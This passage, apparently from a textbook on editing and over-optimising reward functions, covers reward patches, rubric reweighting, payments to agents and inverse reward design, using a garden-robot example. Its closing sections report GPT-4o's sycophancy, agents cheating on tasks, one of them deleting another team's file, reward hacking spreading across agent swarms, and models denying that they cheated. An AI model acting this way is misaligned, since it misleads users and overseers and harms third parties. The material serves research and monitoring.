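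Even the reduced number of comparisons is large. Each round used 361 on the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 on insulin dosing and 6,241 on pandemic policy. A program supplied all the answers by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the true reward. The researchers say that collecting so many from human experts would be prohibitively expensive. Real people may also choose differently than the formula predicts, and the results got worse when the researchers doubled the noise in the tomato task.

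Replacing the reference policy with an untrained network made little difference to the results, so the method works with almost any reference policy. But when a random network replaced the proxy reward, the method no longer reached near-optimal behaviour on the tomato task. The proxy reward therefore has to contain useful information, even if an agent trained on it behaves badly.

The researchers also prove that, once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes that the answers contain no errors and compare every relevant pair of runs by regret. It doesn't cover the longer training that made the insulin controller worse in the test described earlier.

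### Patching the reward near bad states

Sometimes people know that a behaviour should stop but can't say how good the alternatives are. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) propose a way to use such judgements. They keep the reward model separate from any agent and maintain it much as programmers maintain software. Automated testers search for states with wrongly high rewards, and someone proposes a fix. The fix must withstand further attacks and pass *regression tests*, which check that it hasn't damaged behaviour that was already good. A human expert then approves it.

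That paper proposes a plan but reports no experiments. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) implements and tests part of it. The starting reward comes from a network that learns to compress and reconstruct states from demonstrations. States that the network reconstructs well get a high reward because they usually resemble the demonstrations. But the network can also reconstruct some unfamiliar states well, and these get a high reward they shouldn't. For example, a walking robot might earn reward for holding an odd pose.

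Each patch lowers the reward around one such state. With a single network, the patched reward is

$$r'(s)=\max\Big(0,\;r_0(s)-\lambda\,\min\Big[1,\;\sum_j \eta_j\,e^{-\lVert z(s)-c_j\rVert^{2}/2\sigma_j^{2}}\Big]\Big)$$

where $r_0$ is the original reward and $z(s)$ is the network's compressed description of the state. Patch $j$ has a centre $c_j$, a width $\sigma_j$ and a strength $\eta_j$, and $\lambda$ scales all the patches together. (The actual model combines several networks and also caps the reward from above.) Suppose a state has a reward of 0.9, and a patch has a strength of 0.8, with $\lambda$ at 1. At the patch's centre, the reward falls to 0.1. One width away it is about 0.41, and three widths away it is 0.89, almost unchanged.

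Before accepting a patch, the method checks whether it lowers the reward of protected states from the demonstrations. If it does, the method rejects or narrows the patch. During training, the system looks up only the patches near the current state, so thousands of patches needn't slow training much.

In the main test, a simple program flagged highly rewarded states in which any measurement, such as a joint angle, lay outside the range seen in the demonstrations. Agents then trained on the patched reward together with the environment's own reward. Average returns over five training runs were:

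| Simulated robot | Original learned reward | Patched reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 342 | 341 |
| Hopper | 3,540 | 3,544 |
| Walker2d | 4,146 | 4,535 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,646 | 11,091 |
| Ant | 3,974 | 4,816 |

The largest gain came with the four-legged Ant, but its returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 1,099 before patching and 594 after. These returns measure progress on the task, so they show that patches can improve training but provide little evidence of whether a patch stops behaviour that people object to.

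Malomgré and Simoens wrote four rules for simulated four-legged robots walking through corridors: keep away from walls, stay near the usual route, keep to the right, and keep a distance from other robots. The demonstrations contained no preference for either side of the corridor. After they patched the reward, time spent on the right-hand side rose from 50% to 98%, and collisions fell from 1.90 to 0.27 per robot. But the edit could also lower the success rate. At one setting where robots kept right 96% of the time, no training run reached a success rate of 50%.

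At 0.9 collisions per robot, the patched robots got more done than robots given a penalty based on checking the rule directly at every step. Their throughput was 3.83, against 3.63 with a graduated penalty and 3.03 with a strict one.

Patches worked less well when the demonstrations broke the rules. In one version of the Ant task, about 78% of the training states violated at least one limit on speed, tilt or hip movement. Patching reduced violations only from 88.4% to 80.2%, although the return rose from 2.89 to 5.22. Checking the limits at every step cut violations to 1.9%, but the robot barely moved and its return fell to 0.20. Most of these runs stopped about halfway through the planned training, so the numbers are provisional. The regression check may hinder patching in such cases, because it protects demonstrated states that break the new rules.

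When a rule is easy to check and matters more than performance, it is better to check it directly. Patches should be most useful when each judgement takes a lot of time or effort, for example because it needs a person or a long simulation, since the reward can reuse the judgement without repeating it. Malomgré and Simoens used only programmed checks that were easy to run, so nobody has yet measured that advantage.

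### Changing the weights of readable criteria

A language model's reward is hard to patch state by state because there are too many possible answers. Beigi and colleagues' IR3 finds unwanted features in a learned reward and removes them. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with named criteria, so developers can see what each weight is for.

The researchers began with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a long document that describes how the models should behave. A language model turned it into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty, helping with harmful acts and giving needlessly harsh feedback. Each item measures one behaviour on a scale with a single direction, so harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are separate items and developers can discourage both. Many items hardly varied in the planned experiments, so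 the researchers used 89.

For each answer, a language model gives a score on every item, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores. To set the starting weights, the researchers had the model rank several answers to each prompt while consulting the constitution, then fitted weights that best explained the rankings. They did this separately for three open models with 12 to 20 billion parameters. An edit then changes only the chosen weights. To shift political lean, for example, they used

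$$R'=R+\frac{b}{2}\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{right}}-g_{\text{left}})$$

where $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{left}}$ score how fully an answer develops conservative and liberal arguments, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the unedited reward. With $b$ at 1, an answer that leads by one point on conservative argument gains half a standard deviation.

The researchers scored a fixed set of candidate answers to each prompt, picked the one with the highest edited reward, and fine-tuned the model to copy it. Increasing $b$ moved all three models towards conservative answers, including on seven groups of topics left out of training, such as abortion and guns. The models' political leanings covered a range similar to that of existing language models.

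They also raised the weight on helpfulness, using requests for which the more helpful answer was less safe. The models became both more helpful and more harmful. Editing the weight lets developers choose a point on this trade-off without collecting new preferences. The two kinds of edit were mostly independent, but making the models more helpful also made some of them more liberal, especially the Gemma model when it had a strong conservative weighting. Scores for knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable across the edits, though some fine-tuned models scored lower than the originals.

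#### Finding an incentive nobody intended

The readable weights also revealed a mistake. Gemma's fitted reward gave a positive weight to *sycophancy* (changing one's judgement to please the user), which the constitution explicitly discourages. The weight was near zero for the Qwen model and negative for GPT-OSS.

Suppose, for example, that two reviews of a poem differ only in useful detail and sycophancy. The honest review scores 3.5 for detail and 0 for sycophancy, and the flattering one scores 3 and 2. If detail has a weight of 1 and sycophancy a weight of 0.4, the flattering review gets a higher reward (3.8) than the honest one (3.5). Changing the sycophancy weight to −0.4 lowers the flattering review's reward to 2.2, so the honest review gets the higher reward.

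To detect sycophancy, the judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a fresh answer and checks whether the model's assessment has changed. Counting compliments wouldn't work because praise can be sincere. The edited reward also penalises contradicting the user just to appear independent. In a test, the models rated the same text for users who said they liked it and users who said they disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially narrowed the difference between the two ratings for all three models, including on arguments, which were not part of training. Some difference remained, partly because the judge's scores contain errors.

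Developers can prevent some of these mistakes by restricting the signs of the weights, so that no undesirable behaviour can earn a reward. The version with restricted weights gave similar results.

#### Biased preferences

A rubric can also keep out a bias that it cannot express. Gaebler and colleagues asked models to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men, to a person whose name suggested their gender. They then switched non-stereotyped choices in the recorded preferences to stereotyped ones, with a probability that ranged from 0 to 1.

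Models trained with ordinary neural reward models learned much of this bias and also showed it when recommending films. Models trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric can record that a model treats men and women differently, but it has no item for which jobs the model gives to each, so it has no obvious way to represent a preference for stereotypes.

The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. The researchers fitted the neural reward models to 400 altered pairs of job recommendations, but fitted the rubric's weights to 200 altered pairs and the unaltered rankings from the other experiments. Some of the rubric's stability may come from those unaltered rankings. Restricting the reward to the rubric's items could also exclude a quality that stakeholders value, because more preference data can't add a quality that no item describes.

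Another important limit is that the edited reward only chose among existing answers during training, so the models could not search for new ones that would score well by accident. If every candidate review of a poem is flattering, a sycophancy penalty can only pick the least flattering. Gaebler and colleagues leave open how well the rubric would work in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores.

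### Paying an agent whose reward nobody can rewrite

The residents may have no access to the robot's reward because a delivery company owns it. They can still offer the robot extra reward for going round the flowers. In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (2008), Zhang and Parkes study this problem under the name *policy teaching*. An interested party can attach payments to states but can't otherwise control the agent. If the payment in state $s$ is $\Delta(s)$, the aim is to

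$$\text{maximise } G(\pi_\Delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\Delta}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Delta(s_t)\Big]\le B$$

Here $\pi_\Delta$ is the agent's best policy when the payments are added to its own reward, $G$ is the value of that policy to the interested party, and $B$ is the budget. Only payments that the agent collects count towards the budget. Zhang and Parkes prove that finding the best payments is NP-hard, so the computing time may grow very quickly with the size of the task. They also give a formulation that standard optimisation software can solve.

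The right payment depends on the agent's reward, which the interested party may not know. Zhang and Parkes therefore use the agent's responses to learn about it. They pick a possible reward that is consistent with the responses so far, and offer payments that should work if it is correct. If the agent doesn't respond as predicted, that reward must be wrong, and the agent's response narrows the range of rewards that remain. In their experiments, they usually found the best payments after a few offers.

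Suppose a perfectly optimising robot has a step cost of 1 and crosses the bed because the detour takes 7 steps. Its flower penalty is then at most 4, and the residents need to pay $4-w$ per trip to change its route. They can afford 3. The search might go as follows:

| Payment offered for the detour | Robot's route | What the residents learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Crosses | $w$ is at most 2 |
| 3 | Goes round | $w$ is at least 1 |
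| 2.5 | Goes round | $w$ is at least 1.5 |

The residents now know that 2.5 is enough and that no payment below 2 will work. They don't need the exact value of $w$, because they only have to predict how the robot responds to an offer. If $w$ had been 0.5, the robot would have turned down even the payment of 3, and the residents would have learned that their budget was too small.

No finite reward bonus makes a noisy robot fully reliable. In the original garden, where the detour takes 5 steps, raising the rate from 73% to 95% requires a bonus of 1.94 if $\beta$ is 1. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and $w$ is 4, it requires 3.89, so an error in the choice model affects the size of the bonus needed as well as the result.

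Payments have weaknesses that other edits lack. The residents have to keep paying, and an agent that understands the procedure can refuse low offers to get better ones later. The residents must also choose carefully what to pay for. If they pay the robot 5 whenever it passes a certain corner, and it can circle back in 4 steps, it gains 1 from every lap and may never deliver the parcel. The agent also has to be able to respond to payments, which a trained network can't do once its weights no longer change.

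### Choosing an edit

| Edit | Access needed | Main cost | Side effects seen or expected | Behaviour nobody listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | The reward's code and a way to retrain | A training run for every attempt | Rewards that suit only one algorithm or its settings | Comes to light only if someone watches the new agent |
| PBRR | A reasonable proxy, a reference policy and people's comparisons | Hundreds or thousands of comparisons per round, plus retraining | Can settle on a policy that is merely better than the reference | Keeps the proxy's reward unless the correction network changes it by accident |
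| Patches | A learned reward with a usable description of states, and something to flag bad ones | Finding and testing patches, plus retraining | Slower learning, and weak control where demonstrations break the rule | Keeps the learned reward unless it lies near a patch |
| Reweighting criteria | A rubric, a reliable judge and the model's weights | Scoring every answer on every item, plus fine-tuning | Related behaviours can shift together | Has no weight of its own, and may change if it accompanies something that has one |
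| Policy teaching | A way to pay the agent and watch it | Continuing payments | Agents may hold out, or exploit a badly placed payment | Remains subject to the agent's own reward |

The behaviour nobody listed can change even when its reward stays the same. Suppose the robot can also reach the door across a lawn in 6 steps, and nobody has said whether they mind. With $w = 3$ and $\beta = 1$, crossing the bed and crossing the lawn are both worth 4, while the detour is worth 5. The residents can add 1.94 to the flower penalty, or they can pay the robot 1.94 for taking the detour:

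| | Detour | Flower bed | Lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Higher flower penalty | 70% | 4% | 26% |
| Payment for the detour | 90% | 5% | 5% |

The penalty moves trips from the flowers to the other routes in proportion to how often the robot already used each one, so some go to the lawn. The bonus draws trips away from both alternatives. PBRR and patches mainly lower rewards, so there is a risk that an agent will switch from one bad behaviour to another that nobody has considered. Bonuses carry the opposite risk, because they also suppress unlisted behaviour that may be better than the behaviour people chose to reward. In the 4-step path example, a large enough bonus for the 5-step detour would have kept the robot from finding the best route.

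Before making an edit, the residents should write down which behaviours they expect to change, by how much, and which should stay the same. For example, they might predict that a higher flower penalty will raise the detour rate to 95%. If they observe only 70%, either the robot has another option or their estimate of its reward is wrong, and they can look at the lawn to find out which.

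## Training on the edited reward and detecting exploitation

Retraining the delivery robot on an edited reward moves it towards whatever behaviour earns the most under that reward. The robot may hardly ever have behaved this way before, in which case the residents have little data to check whether the reward scores that behaviour correctly.

### A small average error can hide a large one

Suppose a greenhouse stands between the robot and the door. Driving through it takes only 2 steps but breaks glass, a loss of 28 for the residents. With a flower penalty of 4, the detour is worth 5, crossing the bed is worth 3 and the greenhouse route is worth −20.

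The residents fit a reward to 10,000 past trips. The robot took the detour on 5,000 of them, crossed the bed on 4,999, and went through the greenhouse once. The fitted reward is exactly right about the first two routes but has no term for glass, so it values the greenhouse route at 8. Its average error over the recorded trips is only 28/10,000, or 0.0028, but a robot that optimises this reward perfectly goes through the greenhouse every time, with a regret of 25.

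An average error below 0.0025 would have ruled this out, because the greenhouse route can overtake the detour only if the errors on the two routes add up to at least 25, and each route makes up at least one trip in 10,000. If only one recorded trip in 100,000 had gone through the greenhouse, the residents would need an average error below 0.00025. Whatever error they tolerate, greenhouse trips could be rare enough in the data for this mistake to go unnoticed.

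Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a low enough expected error on test data guarantees low regret, even in the worst case. But they also prove that, for any fixed level of error, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to achieve that error and still produce a policy with large regret. The second result doesn't show how often this happens, but it does mean that developers can't judge a reward model by its test error without knowing which behaviours the test data cover.

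Fluri and colleagues also show that similar problems persist when training penalises departures from the old policy, as RLHF usually does. Applying the earlier formula for training with a KL penalty to the robot's recorded trips shows how:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Trips through the greenhouse | Average fitted reward | Average target reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
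| 2 | 0.07% | 4.46 | 4.45 |
| 1 | 0.35% | 4.77 | 4.67 |
| 0.5 | 7.3% | 5.19 | 3.13 |
| 0.25 | 97% | 7.91 | −19.25 |

A penalty weight of 1 works well here, but only because the error is 28. If the fitted reward had valued the greenhouse route at 20 instead of 8, the robot would go through the greenhouse on 99.8% of trips with a weight of 1. The residents can't choose a safe weight without some idea of how wrong the reward is about behaviour they have rarely seen. The penalty gives some protection, but they still need data on the greenhouse.

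### Why performance rises and then falls

In the table, the fitted reward keeps rising as the penalty weight falls, while the target reward rises and then collapses. Researchers call this *over-optimisation* and often explain it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The repaired reward for insulin dosing may be another example, since training on it for too long led to worse results.

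*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "gold" reward instead. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels. They then optimised against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by *best-of-n sampling*, generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward.

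If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fit the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation erodes them. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one used for noisy choice.) With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, for example, the gain from best-of-n sampling peaks at $d=2.5$ and falls to zero at $d=5$. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it on values of $n$ up to 60,000.

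More data and larger proxy models gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones but did not over-optimise more.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain why training on a proxy reward can first raise the target reward and then lower it. The paper represents each policy as a point that records how often the policy takes each action in each state, counting later steps less. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face. After that, the policy can only move along the face, which may lower the target reward even if the earlier movement raised it.

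Suppose a delivery robot can make up to one delivery and ring the doorbell up to twice each hour. The proxy reward gives 1 for each delivery and 0.5 for each ring, because its designers took ringing as a sign of arrival. The residents also value each delivery at 1, but they value each ring at −0.5.

Training starts with no deliveries or rings and increases deliveries twice as fast as rings, because the proxy reward rises fastest in that direction. Deliveries reach their limit at 0.5 rings an hour, where the proxy reward is 1.25 and the target reward is 0.75. After that, only more ringing can increase the proxy reward. At 2 rings an hour, the proxy reward is 2 and the target reward is back to 0.

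Karwowski and colleagues found such declines in 19.3% of 30,400 combinations of small simulated environments, rewards and settings. They generated the rewards at random, so this figure doesn't estimate how often proxies written by people fail. Declines were less likely when the angle between the proxy and the target was small.

Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, does not prevent over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold reward. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off but did not remove over-optimisation.

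More recent work asks how far a given amount of preference data can take a model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove an upper limit on the average gain for a simplified model in which the rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

$M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When $K$ is small, it limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, the amount of data limits the gain instead, and further optimisation risks exploiting errors in the proxy. The researchers therefore recommend increasing $K$ in line with the logarithm of the amount of data.

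The returns from data diminish quickly. If $p$ is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a gain of at most $3.3\sigma$ and a million support at most $4.5\sigma$, so a hundred times as much data raises the maximum gain by about 37%.

In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, the predicted curve fitted the best achievable gains closely. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, but the data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training new policies. They also used the gold reward to find the best stopping point, which a developer who has only the proxy can't do.

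The most pessimistic result is in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), which establishes conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes causes catastrophe. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. Constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, much as a penalty weight of 1 did in the garden. Because the argument concerns fixed objectives, it is a reason to keep correcting the reward during training.

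### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT shows how this can happen in a product. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory, each of which had looked beneficial by itself.

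The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment, and it is hard to tell how much each change contributed because several were made at once.

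Adding a reward signal can weaken the influence of an existing one, even if the existing one is unchanged. Suppose an honest answer scores 4 on the primary reward and gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, while a flattering answer scores 3 and gets a thumbs-up from 85%. If the total reward is the primary score plus $v$ times the share of thumbs-ups, the flattering answer gets a higher total whenever $v$ exceeds 4, despite its lower primary score.

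The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and no deployment evaluation measured it. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check on this change. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had just been added to the reward, so a model that had learned to collect thumbs-ups would probably do well in the trial. The testers' unease was the more independent evidence.

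The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was not acceptable. It changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) that night, then began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In its second account, which concentrated on testing, it said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give spot checks more weight, and let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. Long-term satisfaction should be a better proxy than an immediate rating, but a model could still raise it by making people dependent.

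### Safeguards and their costs

A penalty for departing from the old policy is easy to add and takes little compute, but it also preserves the old policy's faults. It may also have no more effect than stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from the old policy, regardless of the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

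Early stopping needs a rule for when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues suppose that developers know an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy $R_1$ and the target. Training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1})-J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert}\;<\;\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in behaviour, where $\eta$ lists how often the policy takes each action in each state. On the right, $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the size of the proxy reward without the parts that can't affect the ranking of policies.

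In the doorbell example, the proxy's size is 1.12 and its angle to the target is 53°, so training should stop when the gain falls below a threshold of 0.89. The gain is 1.12 at first and drops to 0.5 once only the ringing can increase, so the rule stops training at the right moment. If the designers wrongly believe that the angle is at most 20°, the threshold falls to 0.38, and training continues until the robot rings twice an hour.

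The rule prevented every decline in the experiments when the limit on the angle was correct. It also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops training as soon as reward might decline under any plausible target. The loss was smaller for accurate proxies. The rule is therefore most suitable where a decline would do serious harm.

Another option is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible reward. If the plausible targets are all those of the same size within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, Karwowski and colleagues show that this means maximising

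$$J_{R_1}(\pi)-\tan(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert\,\lVert\eta_\perp\rVert$$

where $\eta_\perp$ is the part of the behaviour that points away from the proxy's direction. With one delivery and 0.5 rings an hour, nothing points away and the score is 1.25. With 2 rings, the proxy reward is 2, but the penalty is also 2, so the score is 0.

Developers can apply the same idea to a short list of candidate rewards, but they have to give the candidates a common zero point. Suppose the residents aren't sure whether breaking the greenhouse glass should carry a penalty of 28 or none. The detour is worth 5 either way, and the greenhouse route is worth −20 or 8, so the cautious choice is the detour, which has the better worst case. Adding 30 to every route under the first candidate doesn't change which route scores higher under it. But the worst case is now 8 for the greenhouse and still 5 for the detour,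 so the robot drives through the glass. Developers can avoid this by measuring each route's reward under every candidate relative to that of the robot's current behaviour. Even then, if breaking the glass deserves no penalty, the cautious robot loses 3 on every trip by taking the detour.

#### Treating the written reward as evidence

The list of plausible rewards has to come from somewhere. In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, in which an agent treats the reward that its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

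$$P(\tilde R\mid R)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\beta\,J_R(\pi_{\tilde R})\big)$$

Here $R$ is the target reward, $\tilde R$ is the written reward, and $\pi_{\tilde R}$ is the policy that the written reward produces in the designer's intended environment. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible target reward.

Suppose the designer imagined a garden without a greenhouse and considered a flower penalty of either 0 or 4. If the true penalty is 4, writing 4 leads to the detour, worth 5, and writing 0 leads to crossing, worth 3. With $\beta=1$, the designer writes 4 with probability 88%. If the true penalty is 0, crossing is worth 7, and the designer writes 4 with probability 12%. If the designer writes 4, a robot that initially considered both penalties equally likely should therefore be 88% sure that the true penalty is 4.

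No route in that garden breaks any glass, so every possible glass penalty is equally consistent with the written reward, and the robot remains as uncertain about the penalty as before. If it plans for the worst case, it avoids the greenhouse. Planning for the average case might not be enough to keep it out. If the robot assigns only a 5% chance to a glass penalty of 28, the greenhouse route has an expected reward of 6.6, which is higher than the detour's.

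The method requires the robot to compute what behaviour many different written rewards would have produced, which is slow in large environments. The method also depends on knowing which environments the designer had in mind. The robot's description of the world has to distinguish glass from open ground, or the robot can't represent uncertainty about how bad it is to break glass. A robot that avoids everything new may also achieve very little.

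#### Agents that ask

Asking a person can reduce the performance an agent loses by being cautious. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), a person and a robot play a game in which both are rewarded according to the person's reward function, which only the person knows. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to watch and ask.

Suppose again that the robot thinks there is a 5% chance that the glass carries a penalty of 28. If it asks first, it takes the greenhouse route when the glass doesn't matter and the detour when it does, for an average reward of 7.85. If it drives through without asking, it averages 6.6, so asking is worth up to 1.25 per trip.

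The robot would stop deferring if it became confident enough that the glass doesn't matter. If asking reduces its reward by 0.5 and it is 99% sure, its expected reward is 7.72 for driving through and 7.47 for asking, so it drives through without asking. That is sensible if its confidence is justified, but a robot can become just as confident in a mistake if its model of people is wrong or its list of possible rewards omits the true one. Critics therefore doubt that uncertainty alone will keep an agent open to correction.

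The person's reliability also matters. At the original 5% chance, and with no penalty for asking, a robot does better to ignore the person if it knows they answer wrongly more than about 30% of the time. Several people may also give conflicting answers. The theory describes an agent that reasons about its uncertainty in this way, but a network trained to play the game might not, given the dispute over whether trained policies pursue their reward at all.

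### Exploitation in current models

Current language models still exploit flaws in their tasks, at widely varying rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
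| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), whose test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so high rates are not inevitable. But even a rate of 0.8% would mean about eight incidents per thousand similar tasks.

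Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

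### Signs to monitor

The clearest sign of exploitation is a training reward that keeps rising while an independent measure levels off or falls. In the greenhouse example, the gap between the fitted and target rewards grows from 0.10 at a penalty weight of 1 to 2.06 at a weight of 0.5. Developers can't see the target reward, but they can have people compare the behaviour of successive versions of the agent during training. If these judgements are added to the reward, they stop being an independent measure, as happened with thumbs-up ratings at OpenAI.

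It also helps to inspect the runs with the highest rewards as well as a random sample. At a penalty weight of 1, the robot drives through the greenhouse on 0.35% of trips, so someone who watches 100 random trips has only a 30% chance of seeing it. A batch of 1,000 trips would include three or four such cases, and sorting by fitted reward would put them at the top, because they score 8 and no other route scores more than 5.

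Developers should inspect a run more closely if separately trained reward models disagree about it, or if it is unlike anything in the data. They should also track how much reward each further change in behaviour adds. If that amount suddenly drops, training may have used up the improvements that people wanted and begun to raise the reward in other ways, as when the robot reached its delivery limit and began ringing more.

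An agent that works through many steps can reach a good final result by taking a prohibited shortcut. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a language model that reviews an agent's full sequence of reasoning and actions and flags any step outside the permitted scope. The institute treats the resulting rates of flagged behaviour as lower limits because the monitor may miss some cases. Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for this monitoring. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the institute's tests on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.

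Where agents share their work, developers should keep monitoring after they catch a cheat. Most of the agents in Vaid's experiments copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Developers should therefore remove the cheat from the shared record and check the agents that have already seen it, including on their next tasks.
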